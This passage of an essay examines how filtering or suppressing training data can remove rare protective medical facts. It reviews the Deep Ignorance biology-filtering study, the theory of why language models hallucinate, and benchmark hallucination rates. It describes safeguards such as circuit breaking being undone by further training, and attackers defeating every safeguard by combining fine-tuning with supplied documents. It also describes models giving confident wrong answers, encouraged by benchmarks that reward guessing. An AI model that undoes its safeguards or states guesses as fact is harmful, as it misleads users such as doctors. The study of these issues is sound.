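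If opt-outs removed 8 percent of documents at random, the chance of losing both papers on the drug interaction would be 0.6 percent. But opt-outs remove whole sites, so if the same publisher owns both papers, the chance is 8 percent. It could be much higher in medicine, since health sites are among those that opt out most. If half of all medical papers were on sites that opted out, the chance would be 25 percent with two independent publishers and 50 percent with one.

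These are calculations. Neither Fan and colleagues nor the experiments with the goldfish loss, the K-FAC edit or VaultGemma measured recall of rare diseases or rare drug effects. The K-FAC edit lowered scores on health questions by more than the average drop, but those questions cover health in general, so they can't show whether the edit affected uncommon facts more than common ones.

A direct test could measure how much suppression lowers recall of drug interactions described in two training documents, compared with those described in two hundred. The models would have to be larger than Fan and colleagues' pair, because a 1.5-billion-parameter model probably recalls few rare interactions even without suppression. The test should also cover warnings and dosage tables, since an output filter may block their exact wording even when the model has learned the content.

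### Removing dangerous knowledge on purpose

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep models from learning biology that might help someone build a weapon. They were mainly concerned with open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can train it further. Existing safeguards, which developers add after the main training, usually fail within a few hundred steps of this further training. The researchers expected that knowledge a model had never learned would be much harder to bring out.

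They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, using the same architecture and amount of training but different filters. The full filter had two stages:

1. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on dual-use biology, which has both beneficial and harmful applications. Software then flagged every training document that contained at least two of these terms.
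2. A small classifier read the flagged documents and kept those it judged harmless.

The stricter version skipped the classifier and deleted everything the software had flagged, about 8 percent of the documents in the main part of training and 9 percent in the final 50 billion tokens. The milder version used the classifier only in that final part, where it deleted 5 percent. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation needed for training.

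The team measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46 percent on the original test, so the team removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. It also made a version that presents each option to the model separately and compares the probabilities the model assigns to them. The filtered models scored no better than chance on that version.

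On the multiple-choice version, filtering also reduced the score, but less than circuit breaking did. Circuit breaking trains a finished model so that dangerous topics scramble its internal activity. However, further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking and had no such effect on the filtered models. The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of dual-use biology text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood.

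O'Brien and colleagues found no apparent loss outside biology in tests of common sense, reading comprehension and 53 academic subjects. They suggest that filtering works for precise scientific knowledge because it comes from a small part of the training data. Filtering works less well for tendencies such as writing abusive text, which don't depend on particular facts. If they are right, protective facts found in few documents would be just as easy to remove by accident.

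The filtered models could still use dangerous information when it was in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the abstract.

### The cost to defenders

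Vaccine researchers and hospital laboratories need much of the knowledge that this filter removes, but the experiment hardly measures their loss. O'Brien and colleagues checked for damage to harmless biology knowledge with high-school and college questions, which cover facts that many texts explain. They left out virology, where a specialist would notice the gaps, because it overlaps too much with the hazardous material.

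The filter also removed a lot of text that was probably harmless. In the final part of training, the classifier approved nearly half of the documents the software had flagged. In the main part, both versions deleted every flagged document without this check. A report on a rare side effect of an antiviral drug could easily contain two flagged terms, and the filter would then delete a protective fact because it appeared near words like "pathogen". O'Brien and colleagues deliberately filtered too much rather than too little, and they expect better classifiers to reduce such mistakes.

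Better classifiers won't help with facts that are both protective and dangerous. Knowing which mutations help a virus spread is useful for spotting a dangerous strain and for making one. A public health agency could try to teach a filtered model these facts through further training, but the model's resistance to such training, which stops an attacker, would also hinder the agency.

Supplying documents is more practical. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could connect its model to a database of dual-use biology only for users it trusts. This depends on the company controlling access, so it would not work for an open-weight model, whose users can supply any document they have. The researchers point out that the model may give these users little extra help, because anyone who can search for the documents can also read them.

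### Why models guess

A filtered model that scores at chance on WMDP-Bio still favors an answer to every question. Models often guess even when they are allowed not to answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

They explain such guesses with a theorem about base models, which have been trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. Under the theorem, a base model's error rate on arbitrary facts is at least about as high as the share of training examples that state a fact found nowhere else in the training data. Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

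Suppose the training data contain a million statements of people's birthdays, and for 200,000 of them, the person's birthday appears nowhere else. If we set aside one statement at random, there is a 20 percent chance that the remaining data don't give that person's birthday. The share of these singletons therefore estimates how often a new question will concern someone whose birthday the model has never seen. This statistical method goes back to Alan Turing.

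On these questions, any date the model gives is a guess among 365. It could avoid mistakes by saying it doesn't know, but training rewards it for matching its training text, where "was born on" is usually followed by a date. A model that matches the text will therefore give a date, which will nearly always be wrong.

The exact bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99 percent, is

error rate ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

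Here s is the share of singletons, w is the smallest number of wrong answers for any question, and N is the number of training examples. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration by comparing how often the model's outputs have a probability above a certain threshold with how often training examples do. If these frequencies differed much, rescaling the model's probabilities would lower its training loss, so ordinary training should keep δ small.

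With s at 20 percent, w at 364 and δ at zero, the formula gives these results:

| Birthday statements in the data | Correction for sample size | Guaranteed error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90 points | none |
| 1 million | 11.8 points | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 1.5 points | 18.0% |

The bound approaches the singleton share for large data sets. It can't be much higher, because Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is close to that share.

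Feldman's theorem concerns the error added by each singleton that a classifier fails to fit, whereas this bound applies even to a model that has memorized every singleton. Suppression would add to the error, and we can estimate the increase in the same way. Suppose another 10 percent of the statements in the data are about people who appear exactly twice. If we set one of these statements aside, the remaining data mention that person once. So about 10 percent of new questions concern people whose birthday appears once, and a method that erased all of those birthdays would raise the share of questions the model can only guess at from 20 to 30 percent.

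### What the bound leaves out

The theorem covers facts that follow no pattern, but drug interactions often follow one. If two drugs are broken down by the same liver enzyme, a model may predict an interaction it has never read about. The bound also guarantees nothing when a question has only one wrong answer, as with "Do these drugs interact?", because the term 2/w then equals 2.

According to *Innovation* (2026), the bound in the theory's earlier version becomes uninformative when the training set is large relative to the number of possible facts missing from it, unless one adds an assumption about how probable those facts are. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) found experimentally that the relationship between singletons and errors varied considerably in strength with the type and size of the model and with the data. A developer therefore can't calculate the error rate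 just by counting the singletons in a training set.

The theorem's most important limit is that it applies only to calibrated base models. A program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" makes no errors, but it is not calibrated in the theorem's sense. Training a base model to be an assistant can make it more like this program, so guessing is not inevitable in a finished product.

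Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination persists because of how developers test their models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for admitting ignorance. Under such grading, a model that is 60 percent sure has an expected score of 0.6 points if it answers and zero if it abstains, and even a guess with a 1 percent chance of being right raises its expected score. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t at 90 percent, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so answering with 60 percent confidence has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 9, or −3.

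### How often current models guess

Leading models now differ greatly in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from a company that compares AI models, measures this with factual questions in six fields, including health and law. It defines the hallucination rate as

rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate's denominator is the number of questions the model did not answer correctly. In the fall of 2026, the rate was 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives 55 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra, both at their highest effort setting.

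Suppose suppression removed 100 rare facts from each model, and the models then handled a question about each fact as they handle other questions they can't answer correctly. Gemini 4 Argon would give about 4 wrong answers and GPT-6.2 Astra about 59. Real suppression might produce different numbers, because a model that keeps traces of a fact could be more likely to guess than one that never saw it. The benchmark can't show whether this happens, because it doesn't compare the same model before and after suppression.

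Knowing more facts does not make a model less likely to guess when it lacks one. Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model, answered 68 percent of the questions correctly and had a net score of 46, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It must therefore have answered about 22 percent wrongly, or more than two thirds of the questions it didn't get right. For Gemini 4 Carbon, that last rate was only 11 percent and the net score was 54. These figures imply that Carbon answered about 59 percent of the questions correctly and 5 percent wrongly, giving less than a quarter as many wrong answers as Fable.

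Some of the incentives that Kalai and colleagues criticize have begun to change. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reports that when the benchmark launched, all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. The company's overall ranking now gives accuracy on the benchmark a weight of 10 percent and avoidance of hallucination 5 percent, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. With these weights, a model that gets 60 percent of the questions right and has a hallucination rate of 10 percent improves its score by guessing only if the guess is at least 59 percent likely to be correct.

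A doctor who asks about the drug interaction has reason to look elsewhere if the model abstains, but may stop looking if it gives a confident wrong answer. Training a model to abstain when it is unsure may not prevent that error. Suppose that 2 percent of drug pairs interact dangerously, and that a model has lost all information about one of these pairs. Its best estimate is a 98 percent chance that the pair is safe. That estimate is well calibrated, because 98 of 100 pairs it knew nothing about would be safe. It would pass even a 90 percent confidence threshold, so the model would tell the doctor that there is no known interaction.

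AA-Omniscience would probably not reveal this problem, because its questions require open answers, such as a name or a number, and a model that lacks the fact has no default answer to give. For a rare hazard, the default answer is usually that there is no danger. A developer who suppresses rare text could reduce the risk by making the model look up every drug pair, even when it is confident, provided the database includes the two papers.
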